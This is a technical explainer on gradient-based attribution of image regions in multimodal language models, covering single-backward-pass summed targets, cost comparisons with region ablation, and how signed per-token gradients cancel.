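# Gradient attribution for multimodal language models: scoring image regions with one backward pass over a whole response

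## How a multimodal model answers, and what it means to credit an image region

A multimodal language model is a neural network that takes an image and some text and writes text in reply. It can answer a question about a photograph, solve a geometry problem from a diagram, or write the code for a web page from a screenshot. Attribution methods estimate how much each part of the input contributed to the output. Gradient attribution methods do this by computing how fast a number derived from the reply would change if each part of the image changed slightly.

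The practical reason to credit image regions is to check a response, which can sound sensible even when it rests on the wrong part of the image or on no part of it. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (Kang, Han et al., 2026) describes models that cite the correct angle in a diagram while attending to an irrelevant area, and models that report figures the image does not contain. A user cannot tell from the text alone whether such a mistake began in perception or in later reasoning.

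A bar chart has four parts: a title, a legend, bars and an axis. The title reads "Tickets sold (thousands)", and the legend assigns blue to 2024 and orange to 2025. Leeds, York and Hull each have a pair of bars. The axis has the city names along the bottom and a scale from 0 to 80 up the side. A user asks which city sold the most tickets in 2025, and how many thousand, and the model replies, "York, about 60." To check that reply, a person would need the legend to find the colour for 2025, the bars to find the tallest orange one, and the axis to read its city and height. The title only repeats what is already in the question. A score for each of the four parts would show whether the model relied on the same parts.

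### From pixels to a sequence of tokens

*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), an introductory book, divides a multimodal model into a vision encoder, a language model, and a connector between them. The encoder cuts the image into small square patches, for instance 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. It then refines these vectors through layers of self-attention, the transformer operation in which each vector draws on all the others. The connector converts the vectors to the size the language model uses for words, often merging neighbours in the process. The resulting vectors are the vision tokens.

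The number of vision tokens depends on the model. Qwen3-VL, an open model family from Alibaba, merges each 2-by-2 block of patch vectors into one token, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). With this merging, an 896-by-896-pixel image becomes 784 tokens, according to *VTCBench* (2025). Google's Gemma 3 cuts an image of the same size into 4,096 patches and averages them down to 256 tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). One token therefore covers 32 by 32 pixels in Qwen3-VL and 56 by 56 in Gemma 3. In Gemma 3, the chart's whole legend might fall into three or four tokens, and if the blue and orange entries share a token, per-token scores cannot separate them.

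The encoder mixes information across patches, so the token at the legend's position may also carry information about the bars. Covering the legend's pixels is therefore a different intervention from deleting its tokens. In Qwen3-VL, the image also enters the language model at several depths, because features from three levels of the encoder are added to the working vectors of the language model's first three layers. A gradient taken only at the first entry point would miss the others.

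The user's question becomes tokens too, each a word or a piece of a word with its own vector. The model joins the vision tokens and question tokens into one sequence, with the vision tokens first in the layout that *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) describes. Each reply token is added to the end, so *DEX-AR* (2026) writes the sequence length at any step as the number of vision tokens, prompt tokens and reply tokens so far, added together. The model takes in vision tokens but writes only text tokens, and training leaves the vision tokens out of the loss, as the *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) explains. The probabilities used in attribution are therefore all probabilities of text tokens.

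### The probability of a response

The language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given everything that came before. A rule then either picks the most probable token or draws one at random in proportion to its probability, and the model runs again with that token added. The response is the entire output, including any reasoning the model writes before its answer, as the "thinking" variants of Qwen3-VL do. A span is a chosen part of the response, such as one sentence or one reasoning step.

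Suppose the model gave the tokens of its reply about the chart these probabilities (the figures are invented):

| Token | Probability, given what came before | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| York | 0.80 | −0.22 |
| , | 0.90 | −0.11 |
| about | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| 60 | 0.60 | −0.51 |
| . | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| Whole response | 0.21 | −1.58 |

The probability of the whole response is the product of the five. A product of several hundred such factors becomes too small to handle comfortably, so researchers take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. For an image $I$, a prompt $q$ and a response $y_1, \dots, y_n$,

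$$\log p(y \mid I, q) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid I, q, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the response tokens before position $t$. A log-probability is never above zero, and higher means more probable. A fall of 0.69 means that the probability has halved. For a span, the sum runs over the span's tokens alone. *DeltaTrace* (2026), which attributes the output of text-only reasoning models to tokens of the prompt, defines its target in this way, and its full-response version counts the reasoning, the answer and the token that marks the end.

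A model generates a response one token at a time, because it needs the third token before it can compute probabilities for the fourth. Scoring a finished response is much faster. Each position in the language model draws only on earlier positions, so one can append the entire response to the prompt and run the model once. The output at each position then gives the probability of the next token. This is called teacher forcing. *TPA* (2025), a method for detecting fabricated content in text answers, uses it to process a full response in one parallel pass. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (Xing, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) uses it to rescore a model's own answer with a blurred image in place of the real one.

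Teacher forcing also makes the model's outputs easier to compare when part of the image is covered. It fixes the response at "York, about 60.", so covering the legend changes only the probabilities the model assigns to that response. If the model generated its answer freely, it might write "Leeds, about 70" instead, and there is no obvious way to subtract one sentence from another.

Holding the response fixed can hide the image's influence on a reasoning model's final answer. Suppose the model writes "Orange marks 2025, and the tallest orange bar is York's" before answering. Given those words, "York" in the answer is close to certain whatever happens to the image, and the legend's influence shows up at the word "Orange" instead. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a related example, a picture of an officer. The officer's cap ranked 164th among 176 image patches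 by direct contribution to the target. It ranked 2nd when contributions were summed over every route through the intermediate reasoning, which included words such as "wearing" and "badge". The paper uses this picture to illustrate its own method, so the size of the jump may be unusual. Even so, a score for the answer alone measures something different from a score for the whole response.

### What the question asks of a region

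A single vision token rarely means much by itself because it may cover only an edge or a bit of texture. Researchers therefore group vision tokens, or the pixels behind them, into regions and score each region as a unit. Kang and colleagues cluster the tokens by their features in DINOv3, a separate vision model, and get between 16 and 128 regions per image. They report that the clusters separate axes, legends and data points well on charts. *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses superpixels, an older method that divides an image into small coherent pieces. The four regions in the ticket chart are a simplification, since the median image in Kang and colleagues' collection of charts and web pages had 75.

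Attribution measures how much each image region affects the log-probability of a fixed response, given the image and the prompt. The score is positive for a region that supports the response by making it more probable, and negative for a region that makes it less probable, as a stray label next to the wrong bar might.

Crediting an image region means saying that the answer came from it, whether or not the answer is correct. If the model had misread York's bar and written "about 70", a high score for the bars would mean only that the wrong figure came from them. Xing and colleagues give two examples from counting questions put to LLaVA-1.5, an early open multimodal model. In one, the model focused on the right objects but miscounted them. In the other, it gave the right number while relying on irrelevant parts of the picture.

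### Changing the input, or differentiating

One family of methods changes the input and measures the effect on the output. For example, one can cover the legend, rescore the same response, and record the drop in its log-probability. If covering the legend halved the probabilities of "York" and "60" and left the other three tokens' probabilities unchanged, the log-probability of the response would fall from −1.58 to −2.97. The idea is older than multimodal language models. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) covered parts of an image and observed how a classifier's output changed. Covering a region can mean blurring its pixels or blocking the model's access to certain tokens, among other things, and the choice can change the result.

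The other family of methods uses derivatives. A simple example is the function $f(a, b) = a^2 + 3b$ at $a = 3$ and $b = 1$. The forward pass computes the output from the inputs, storing the intermediate values $a^2 = 9$ and $3b = 3$ and adding them to get 12. The gradient is the list of slopes, one per input, each giving how fast $f$ rises when that input alone increases. The backward pass computes these slopes by going through the same steps in reverse. A change in either term changes the sum by the same amount, so both terms start with a slope of 1. The squaring step multiplies its slope by $2a = 6$, and the tripling step multiplies its slope by 3, so the gradient is (6, 3). As a check, raising $a$ from 3 to 3.01 raises $f$ by about 0.06, and raising $b$ from 1 to 1.01 raises it by 0.03.

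Those small nudges would also have found the slopes, but they require one more forward pass for each input. The backward pass computes every slope at once, whether the function has two inputs or the 2.4 million colour values of an 896-by-896 image. However, a slope only describes how $f$ responds to small changes around the current input. Reducing $a$ from 3 to 0 lowers $f$ by 9, whereas multiplying the slope of 6 by the distance of 3 gives 18. For $b$, the predicted change of 3 is exact because $f$ is linear in $b$. A neural network has many nonlinear terms, like the one containing $a$.

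Some methods draw on both families. Xing and colleagues change the input by masking part of the image, and they use gradients to search for the mask that hurts the answer most. The standard image-processing code isn't differentiable, so they had to rewrite the step that crops the image at several resolutions.

### From one class score to a whole text

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) brought gradient saliency to deep image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, noting that Baehrens and colleagues had already applied a similar technique in Bayesian classification. They differentiated a class's score with respect to an image's pixels and took the largest absolute derivative across the colour channels as each pixel's saliency. Computing the saliency map for each class took one backward pass.

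Gradient attribution differentiates a single number, which in a classifier is the class score. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Jacobian Scopes* that the earlier methods they review all attribute either one class score or one token's log-likelihood. A text response has a probability for each token, five for the reply about the chart and thousands for a long reasoning response, so we must choose how to combine them into one number. The log-probability of the whole response is the obvious candidate because it is already the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities.

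Scoring the whole response at once can include many tokens that depend little on the image. Xing and colleagues compared token probabilities with the real image and with a fully blurred one, and in their examples most tokens' probabilities hardly changed. In a reply that named Leonardo da Vinci as the painter of a picture, the model could predict the later fragments of the name from the earlier ones, with or without the painting. The comma and the full stop after "York" and "60" would probably behave the same way. Chen and colleagues add that gradients are sensitive to cumulative effects in long sequences and easily disturbed by noise, though they are arguing for a competing method that uses no gradients.

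Because probabilities are normalised, a token's log-probability can rise when its rivals' scores fall, even if its own score stays the same. For this reason, Simonyan and colleagues used the raw class score instead of the probability when they generated images typical of a class. With log-probabilities, a region can receive credit for "York" by making "Leeds" less likely, and the attribution score does not distinguish this from direct support.

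Long responses increase the computation needed to credit image regions, whether for single tokens or for the whole response. *TRACE* (2026) lists mean reasoning lengths for a set of language models, from about 500 tokens for gpt-oss-120b to about 5,200 for QwQ-32B, and each pass through the network has to cover the response along with the image and the prompt. A backward pass also needs the forward pass's intermediate values, like those stored in the small example, and they take up more memory as the sequence grows. Kang and colleagues take 2,000 tokens and 50 regions as a typical case, so finding which region supported which word means scoring 100,000 pairs of token and region. Methods that differentiate for one token at a time need more computation as the response gets longer. In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), it grows roughly in proportion to the number of target tokens.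 Scoring regions for the response as a whole requires only 50 numbers, which Kang and colleagues count as 50 forward passes if one removes the regions in turn, or a single forward-backward pair if one differentiates the total.

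## One backward pass for a whole response

For a text response, the number that gradient attribution differentiates is usually the summed target, the log-probability of the response or of a chosen span. Given a set $S$ of chosen positions, it is

$$F_S = \sum_{t \in S} \log p(y_t \mid I, q, y_{<t}).$$

$F_S$ is −1.58 when $S$ covers the whole reply about the ticket chart and −0.22 when it covers only "York". *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (2026), a paper on vision-language models, sums the cross-entropy (the negative log-probability) over the content tokens of a generated answer. Some versions use a weighted sum.

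The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. For any image input $x$, whether vision tokens or pixels,

$$\nabla_x F_S = \sum_{t \in S} \nabla_x \log p(y_t \mid I, q, y_{<t}).$$

Each term on the right is a per-token gradient. The reply "York, about 60." has five, each an array with the same shape as the image input, and the summed gradient is their entry-by-entry sum. One can compute this sum without computing the five arrays individually.

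We can add a second output, $g_2 = 2a^2 - b$, to the earlier example $g_1 = a^2 + 3b$, again at $a = 3$ and $b = 1$. The two gradients are (6, 3) and (12, −1), which add up to (18, 2). Two separate backward passes would each go through the squaring step, but a backward pass from $g_1 + g_2$ goes through it only once. The slope at $a^2$ is 1 from $g_1$ plus 2 from $g_2$, and multiplying that 3 by $2a = 6$ gives 18. For $b$, the slopes 3 and −1 partly cancel, leaving 2, and this cancellation can't be seen from the total alone.

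The same saving applies to a full model. Let $J$, the Jacobian, be the matrix whose rows are the per-token gradients. For a 2,000-token response and the 2.4 million colour values of an 896-by-896 image, $J$ has 4.8 billion entries. The sum of its rows is $\mathbf{1}^\top J$, a row of ones multiplied by the matrix, which is called a vector-Jacobian product. Because a network is a chain of steps, $J$ is a product with one matrix per step, $J = J_m \cdots J_2 J_1$. Reverse-mode differentiation evaluates $\mathbf{1}^\top J_m \cdots J_2 J_1$ from the left, so each multiplication turns one row of numbers into another, and the computer never builds $J$.

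The product takes the same amount of computation whatever numbers are in the left-hand vector. For the five-token reply, (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) gives the gradient for "York", (0, 0, 0, 1, 0) gives the gradient for "60", and (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) gives the summed gradient. A backward pass for "60" alone already goes through every layer and the positions before it. Starting from all five tokens adds a little work at the output layer and almost none below it. Computing the five rows separately takes five products.

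### From a response to region scores

The procedure has six steps:

1. Generate the response as usual, without tracking gradients, and keep the exact sequence of tokens. Converting the text back into tokens later can split words differently.
2. Run the teacher-forced pass over the prompt and response with gradient tracking on.
3. Read off the log-probability of each chosen token and add them up.
4. Run one backward pass from the total to the vision tokens or the pixels.
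5. Reduce each vision token's gradient, which is a vector, to one number.
6. Add up the numbers within each region.

In pseudocode, for a model whose image enters at one point only:

```
response = generate(image, prompt)              # no gradients

V = connector(encoder(image))                   # vision tokens
track_gradients(V)
logits = language_model(V, prompt, response)    # teacher forcing
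logp   = log_softmax(logits)

F = sum(logp[pos(t) - 1, response[t]] for t in S)
grad = backward(F, V)                           # one backward pass

s[i]     = l2_norm(grad[i])                     # each vision token i
score[k] = sum(s[i] for i in region[k])         # each region k
```

The "− 1" is needed because the output at each position predicts the next token. Omitting it would score the wrong tokens without causing an error. A simple check is to compare the log-probabilities from the teacher-forced pass with those from generation, which should agree apart from rounding. Turning off gradients for the model's weights saves memory. Otherwise the backward pass computes a gradient for every weight, which takes about 16 GB for a model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each.

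Steps 5 and 6 can take several forms. In *Entropy-Gradient Grounding*, Gröpl, Jung and colleagues (2026) score each vision token by the length (L2 norm) of its gradient vector. They differentiate the entropy of the model's next-token distribution, usually at the first answer token, which measures how undecided the model is. The backward pass from there matches the pseudocode. They then smooth the map, keep the high-scoring tokens, and add up the original scores within each connected patch, so their regions come from the gradient itself. Kang and colleagues instead fix the regions beforehand with DINOv3, which takes about 45 milliseconds per image, and add up token scores within each region. A norm is never negative, so it can't distinguish a region that supports the response from one that counts against it.

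### Stopping at the vision tokens or going on to the pixels

The pseudocode stops at the vision tokens. One can instead track gradients on the pixels and let the backward pass continue through the connector and the vision encoder. The gradient for a pixel $x$ then collects a contribution from every vision token that the pixel affected:

$$\nabla_x F = \sum_i \left(\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{v_i} F.$$

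The two choices can credit different parts of the picture because the encoder mixes information across patches. If the legend's token carries information about the tallest orange bar, a gradient that stops at the vision tokens credits the legend for it, whereas a pixel gradient credits the bar. The appropriate choice depends on the question. The token gradient corresponds to hiding vision tokens from the language model, and the pixel gradient corresponds to covering part of the picture.

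The pixel version takes more memory and compute because the encoder has to store its intermediate values and run its own backward pass. In Qwen3-VL, the encoder processes 3,136 patches for an 896-by-896 image before merging them into 784 tokens. Pixel gradients also apply to the resized and rescaled array that enters the encoder, so one has to map them back to the original file. Kang and colleagues use a pixel gradient called InputGrad as a baseline, taking the norm over the pixels behind each vision token. They describe its maps as often noisy and poorly aligned with meaningful regions.

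Models like Qwen3-VL feed image features into the language model at several depths. A pixel gradient covers all of these depths automatically, but a token gradient does so only if the code tracks gradients on each extra feature set and combines the results.

### Direct and indirect influence

In the earlier response that opens with "Orange marks 2025" and ends with "York, about 60," the legend can affect the answer directly, when the position that predicts "York" attends to the legend's vision tokens. It can also affect the answer indirectly. The position of "Orange" attends to the legend, which changes the hidden state (the working vector) at that position, and the position that predicts "York" then attends to that hidden state.

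A summed gradient includes both kinds of influence. Teacher forcing fixes the response tokens, but the model still computes the hidden states at those positions from the image. *DeltaTrace* notes the same for text, where the hidden representations of a fixed response change with the prompt. The backward pass applies the chain rule to every connection in the network, so it adds up the direct route, the route through "Orange", and routes through several earlier tokens in turn. When $S$ contains only the answer, the reasoning tokens add no log-probability to $F_S$, but gradient still flows back to the image through their hidden states.

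Kang and colleagues remove a region by blocking attention from every position to its vision tokens, in all layers and heads. This cuts both direct and indirect routes, so their ablation effect covers the same routes as the summed gradient.

Methods that start from attention have to add up the routes explicitly. Yuan and colleagues build a matrix $\widehat{W}$ of direct contributions between every pair of tokens, so entries of $\widehat{W}^k$ correspond to routes with $k$ hops. Tokens draw only on earlier tokens, so the series ends, and its total is $(\mathbf{I} - \gamma \widehat{W})^{-1} - \mathbf{I}$, where $\gamma$ sets how much the longer routes count. A gradient needs no such setting. The entries of $\widehat{W}$ are also averages over layers, so the total includes routes that reach a token in a late layer and leave it from an early one. No signal can take such a route in a single forward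 pass, and a gradient doesn't include them. Unlike a gradient, however, the matrix isn't limited to tiny changes in the input.

The summed gradient leaves out the image's effect on which tokens the model chose. With the legend hidden, the model might have written "Blue marks 2025", compared the blue bars, and answered "Leeds", but teacher forcing feeds "Orange" to the later positions whatever the image shows. Differentiating through the token choice wouldn't capture this effect either, because a tiny change in the image almost never changes which token is most probable. If "Orange" is in $S$, the legend still receives credit for it, since the token's log-probability depends on the legend, but not for the different answer that would have followed from "Blue".

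Averaging over many responses can recover part of this. Let $a$ be the answer and $r$ the reasoning before it. The probability of the answer, with the reasoning left free, is the sum of $p(r, a \mid I, q)$ over all possible $r$, and differentiating its logarithm gives

$$\nabla \log p(a \mid I, q) = \mathbb{E}_{r \mid a, I, q}\big[\nabla \log p(r, a \mid I, q)\big].$$

The term in brackets is the summed gradient of one complete response. We can therefore sample many responses at the model's own probabilities, keep those that end in "York, about 60.", and average their summed gradients to estimate how a slight change in the image would shift the probability of reaching that answer by any line of reasoning. Each kept response requires another forward-backward pair, and a single response gives only a one-sample estimate.

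### Counting the passes

Removing $K$ regions one at a time takes $K$ forward passes, plus one with the image intact. Computing the gradient of the summed target takes one forward and one backward pass. Computing a separate gradient map for each of $T$ tokens takes one forward pass and $T$ backward passes.

In Kang and colleagues' typical case of 2,000 tokens and 50 regions, removal takes 51 forward passes, while the gradient method takes one forward-backward pair. One pair is enough because the method uses "a loss aggregated over the T tokens". By a rule of thumb from training, a backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so the pair would equal about three forward passes. Attribution may take somewhat less, because it needs no gradients for the weights.

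| Result | Method | Passes | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 region scores for the whole response | Remove each region | 51 forward | 51 |
| 50 region scores for the whole response | Summed target | 1 forward, 1 backward | 3 |
| 50 region scores for each of 25 reasoning steps | One summed target per step | 1 forward, 25 backward | 51 |
| 50 region scores for each of 2,000 tokens | One backward pass per token | 1 forward, 2,000 backward | 4,001 |

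For a whole response, the summed target takes about 17 times less compute than removal. This advantage shrinks as more detail is needed, because removal provides the detail without extra passes. Each teacher-forced pass produces a log-probability for every token, so the 51 removal passes yield scores for all 100,000 combinations of token and region, which can then be added up by sentence or step. A single backward pass yields only 50 totals, one per region.

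With 50 regions, the two methods require the same amount of compute at 25 spans, the number of reasoning steps in Kang and colleagues' example chess problem. The true crossover is probably a little higher, because a backward pass from an early step involves only the positions before it. With 128 regions, the most that their clustering produces, the crossover is at 64 spans.

Forward-mode differentiation would also give the whole table of tokens and regions. Each pass carries the effect of one small input change forward through the network to all 2,000 tokens. It needs one pass per region, so it takes no fewer passes than removal.

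Several published methods compute a separate map for every token, which takes more computation than a single pass. *GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025) runs one backward pass per generated token and then combines the maps into one. It weights each token's map by a quantity computed from that map, so one backward pass over a summed score couldn't reproduce the result. *DEX-AR* differentiates a separate score for each generated token at each layer. *HETA* uses one token's log-probability as its target because a model that writes token by token has to be explained at each position.

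### Memory

A backward pass needs more memory than a removal pass because it reuses the layers' intermediate values. In a removal pass, the computer can discard most of a layer's values once the next layer has used them. For a sequence of 3,000 tokens (2,000 of response, 784 of image and the rest prompt) in a model with 28 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers at two bytes each, one copy of the vectors passed between the layers takes about 0.7 GB. The values inside the layers take several times more.

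Checkpointing reduces memory use by storing only the vectors passed between layers and recomputing the inside of each layer when the backward pass reaches it. This takes about one extra forward pass, which would raise the compute for the summed target from the equivalent of three forward passes to four. *DeltaTrace* uses this method, recomputing one layer at a time. On Qwen3-8B, its peak memory was 18.76 GB, including about 16 GB for the model's weights at two bytes each. DeltaTrace runs the model on both the original and the masked prompt, so an ordinary gradient should need less memory.

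Attention matrices are a bigger problem because each attention head has one weight for every pair of positions, so memory use grows with the square of the sequence length. With 28 layers of 28 heads, the 3,000-token sequence has about 7 billion weights, which take 14 GB at two bytes each. Their gradients take another 14 GB.

Modern models avoid storing these matrices. FlashAttention computes the weights in small blocks, using each block immediately and then discarding it, so memory use grows only linearly with sequence length. An ordinary backward pass can do the same, recomputing each block as needed. Taking gradients with respect to the vision tokens or pixels therefore doesn't require storing attention weights.

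Methods that multiply attention weights by their gradients need access to those weights. *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* and *GLIMPSE* both do this, so they have to run the model with ordinary attention or use special code that works block by block. The extra memory hardly matters for a short answer, but it can determine whether the calculation fits on one GPU when a reasoning response runs to several thousand tokens.

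Even methods without gradients can face this limit. Kang and colleagues' method, vSTREAM, predicts region scores from attention weights. To save memory, it favours the middle layers, averages the weights over each span as soon as the span ends, and stores them at 16-bit precision. Kang and colleagues report using ordinary attention in "cross-modal layers" and FlashAttention in text-only layers. But they also state that all four of their models put image and text into one sequence. Such models have no separate text-only layers, so the exact set-up is unclear.

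### The timing figures for vSTREAM

vSTREAM is the source of a widely different estimate of what gradients cost. It has a small linear formula with one weight per attention head, which Kang and colleagues train to predict ablation effects. They use 2,000 examples with 32 random removals each, and report about 4.5 hours on a single GPU. After training, the formula scores regions while the model writes, with no extra passes through the model.

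In the paper's complexity comparison, a gradient method needs one forward-backward pair for the entire response, which is hard to reconcile with its timing results. The table below gives the reported times and what each would mean for a 2,000-token response. TAM, as the paper describes it, multiplies attention weights by the size of the vectors they act on and uses no gradients. LibraGrad is a gradient method that prunes and rescales parts of the backward pass.

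| Method | Reported time | Implied time for 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| InputGrad | 2.80 s per 10 tokens | 560 s |
| TAM | 1.90 s per 10 tokens | 380 s |
| Region removal | 150 ms per token | 300 s |
| LibraGrad | 12 ms per token | 24 s |
| vSTREAM | 2.1 ms per token | 4.2 s |

The InputGrad and TAM times are for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, and the others are averages over all four models on an A100 GPU. On Qwen3-VL, vSTREAM takes 0.024 seconds per 10 tokens, and dividing 2.80 by 0.024 gives the paper's headline 117-fold speed-up.

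If InputGrad had needed only one forward-backward pair per response, that pair would have taken more than nine minutes. This is implausible given the paper's training budget, which allows 4.5 hours for 64,000 removal passes, or about 0.25 seconds per pass. Elsewhere, Kang and colleagues estimate 2 to 4 hours for 16,000 passes on an H100 GPU, or 0.45 to 0.9 seconds each.

The baselines probably ran once per token or per short chunk of text. The paper defines InputGrad as the gradient of one token's log-probability and describes removal as needing multiple forward passes for every generated token. In its latency plot, the baseline takes longer as the context grows, until it runs out of memory. TAM needs no backward pass but still takes two thirds as long as InputGrad, which would make sense if both methods re-ran the model over the full context for each token or chunk.

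The paper documents the GPUs, the software versions, the InputGrad formula and how it pools scores by region. It doesn't state how many backward passes InputGrad ran per 10 tokens, whether each required a new forward pass, how long the sequences were, or whether the runs used checkpointing. It also doesn't explain why LibraGrad, which does the work of an ordinary gradient plus some adjustments, has a reported time per token 23 times shorter than InputGrad's. Kang and colleagues remark only that gradient methods such as InputGrad have "higher latency than feature ablation in our region-based setting". Pooling by region is simple addition, so it can't account for the difference, and LibraGrad is 12.5 times faster than removal in the same paper.

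The 117-fold figure therefore doesn't apply to a summed target. If a forward pass takes 0.25 to 0.9 seconds and a backward pass takes twice as long, one of each would take roughly 0.75 to 2.7 seconds, which is less than the 4.2 seconds that vSTREAM spends over 2,000 tokens. This estimate is rough, since the removal passes may have run in batches and on shorter responses. Measurements from *DeltaTrace* suggest that the order of magnitude is right. Its two forward passes and one backward pass on Qwen3-8B took 11.4 seconds for 16 text examples, or about 0.7 seconds per example.

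vSTREAM compares better when one wants a map for every reasoning step. With 25 steps, the gradient method would take about 13 to 46 seconds by the same estimate, or 3 to 11 times as long as vSTREAM. vSTREAM also shows each map while the model is still writing, whereas the procedure above starts only once the response is complete.

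## Which tokens go into the sum, and what the sum hides

One backward pass per response takes little compute because it never computes the per-token gradients individually, so the result can't show whether those gradients agree. Suppose a response has two tokens and an image has two regions, A and B. To keep the arithmetic small, each region has one vision token, represented by two numbers.

| Region | Gradient of first token | Gradient of second token | Summed gradient | Length of the sum | Sum of the lengths |
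|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0) | (−3, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 6 |
| B | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |

Summing the per-token gradients ranks B above A, 2 to 0, but summing their lengths ranks A above B, 6 to 2. Zero is the correct gradient for A because any small change to A that raises the first token's log-probability lowers the second's by the same amount, leaving the log-probability of the response unchanged.

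The rankings differ because the length of a sum is generally smaller than the sum of the lengths:

$$\Big\|\sum_t g_t\Big\| \le \sum_t \|g_t\|,$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient of token $t$. The two sides are equal only when all the gradients point the same way. They don't have to oppose each other for the total to fall short, since (3, 0) and (0, 3) add up to (3, 3), which has a length of 4.2 instead of 6. Absolute values and positive parts also depend on the order of operations. In the first coordinate, A's absolute values add up to 6, while the absolute value of its total is 0. Clipping negative values to zero gives A a score of 3 if one clips before adding and 0 if one clips afterwards.

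Whether A deserves a score of 0 depends on the question. Kang and colleagues define the ablation effect on a span as the sum of the signed effects on its tokens. A region that raises one token's log-probability by 0.4 and lowers another's by 0.4 therefore has an effect of zero, and a gradient score meant to predict this effect should be zero too. Signed contributions cancel in the same way in *DeltaTrace*. They add up to the change in the summed target, so a prompt token that helps one part of the span and hurts another gets the difference. Summing signed effects is right if the question is whether a region made the response as a whole more probable.

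Netting positive and negative effects is misleading when the question is which regions the model used at all. Suppose the ticket chart had "70" misprinted above York's bar. The misprint would support "York" and count against "60". If the two effects were equal, the misprint would score zero, and a person checking the reply would conclude that it had played no part. The same problem may arise when a model changes course while reasoning. If it first writes that Hull's bar looks tallest and then corrects itself, Hull's bar could support the first statement and count against the second.

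Removing an image region yields a separate effect for every token. Adding the signed effects gives the region's net influence, and adding their absolute values gives its total amount of influence. A summed gradient gives only the net influence.

### Keeping opposing effects apart

The simplest remedy is to run one backward pass per span, then add up the lengths. If the two tokens in the example fall into different spans, A scores 6. If they fall into the same span, A still scores 0, so the spans have to separate statements that might conflict. Sentences or reasoning steps are a reasonable choice of span.

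Scoring each span separately takes one backward pass per span. By the earlier rule of thumb, 25 spans take as much compute as 51 forward passes, the same as removing 50 regions. This may be an overestimate. Liu and colleagues timed one short text example at 0.069 seconds for the forward pass and 0.027 seconds for the backward pass, with gradients for the weights turned off. At that ratio, 25 backward passes and one forward pass would take about as long as 11 forward passes. Their example has a single output position and a short input, so the ratio may not hold for a response of thousands of tokens.

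The other extreme is to compute one attribution per token. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) attributes each generated token to all the tokens before it, then averages blocks of the resulting table to get scores between sentences. The table keeps the opposing effects, but averaging signed entries would cancel them again, so one has to take absolute values first. *HETA* avoids this cancellation because its score for each pair of tokens is never negative, but such scores also can't show that a region counted against a token.

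Batching shortens the wait without reducing the compute. One can batch 25 copies of the sequence, sum a different span in each copy, add the 25 totals and run one backward pass. The copies don't interact, so the vision tokens in each copy receive the gradient for that copy's span alone, but the stored intermediate values grow 25-fold. Another version uses less memory by running one forward pass and sending several starting vectors, one per span, back through it together. For a 3,000-token sequence with vectors of 4,096 numbers at two bytes each, every starting vector adds about 25 MB of running gradient between layers, and more inside them.

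Random signs offer a different trade. Give each token's log-probability a sign, $\varepsilon_t = +1$ or $-1$, chosen independently by a fair coin, and differentiate the signed total $\sum_t \varepsilon_t \log p(y_t \mid I, q, y_{<t})$. This changes one line of the earlier pseudocode. The squared length of the resulting gradient is

$$\Big\|\sum_t \varepsilon_t g_t\Big\|^2 = \sum_t \|g_t\|^2 + \sum_{t \neq s} \varepsilon_t \varepsilon_s \, (g_t \cdot g_s),$$

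because $\varepsilon_t^2$ is always 1. For two different tokens, $\varepsilon_t \varepsilon_s$ is equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$, so it averages to zero, and the second sum disappears:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big\|\sum_t \varepsilon_t g_t\Big\|^2 = \sum_t \|g_t\|^2.$$

The expected squared length is 9 + 9 = 18 for A and 1 + 1 = 2 for B. We can check this by working through the signs. When A's two signs match, its gradients cancel and the squared length is 0. When they differ, the total is (6, 0) or (−6, 0) and the squared length is 36, so the average is 18. B's squared lengths in the same two cases are 4 and 0, which average to 2.

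A single draw is unreliable, since half the time it ranks B above A. The variance of one draw is $2\sum_{t \neq s}(g_t \cdot g_s)^2$, which is never more than twice the square of the expected value. Averaging $m$ draws gives a relative error of at most $\sqrt{2/m}$, or 50% for 8 draws and 28% for 25. The bound also holds for a region with many vision tokens if we sum their squared lengths. By the rule of thumb, 8 draws take as much compute as 17 forward passes, and 25 draws take as much as removing 50 regions, so random signs make most sense for a rough ranking of many regions.

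The result also differs slightly from the sum of gradient lengths because squaring gives large gradients more weight. A region that mattered a great deal for one word can therefore outrank a region that mattered a little for fifty. Like any norm, the result can't distinguish a region that supports a word from one that opposes it. *HETA* also uses random signs, but places them on the input vectors to estimate second derivatives that would be too large to compute in full.

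### What to differentiate at each position

So far the target has been a sum of log-probabilities. At each position, the language model first computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. If $z_v$ is the logit of vocabulary token $v$, the log-probability of the response token $y$ is

$$\log p_y = z_y - \log \sum_v e^{z_v},$$

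and its slopes are

$$\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_y} = 1 - p_y, \qquad \frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_v} = -p_v \ \text{ for } v \neq y.$$

The backward pass starts from these slopes, and every later step multiplies them. When the token's probability is 0.5, the slope on its own logit is 0.5. At 0.99 the slope is 0.01, which is 50 times smaller. The slopes on the other tokens' logits add up to $-(1 - p_y)$, so they shrink as well. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026), which is about training reasoning models, derives the same factor, $1 - p_y$, and averages it over blocks of reasoning to show how much training signal each block receives.

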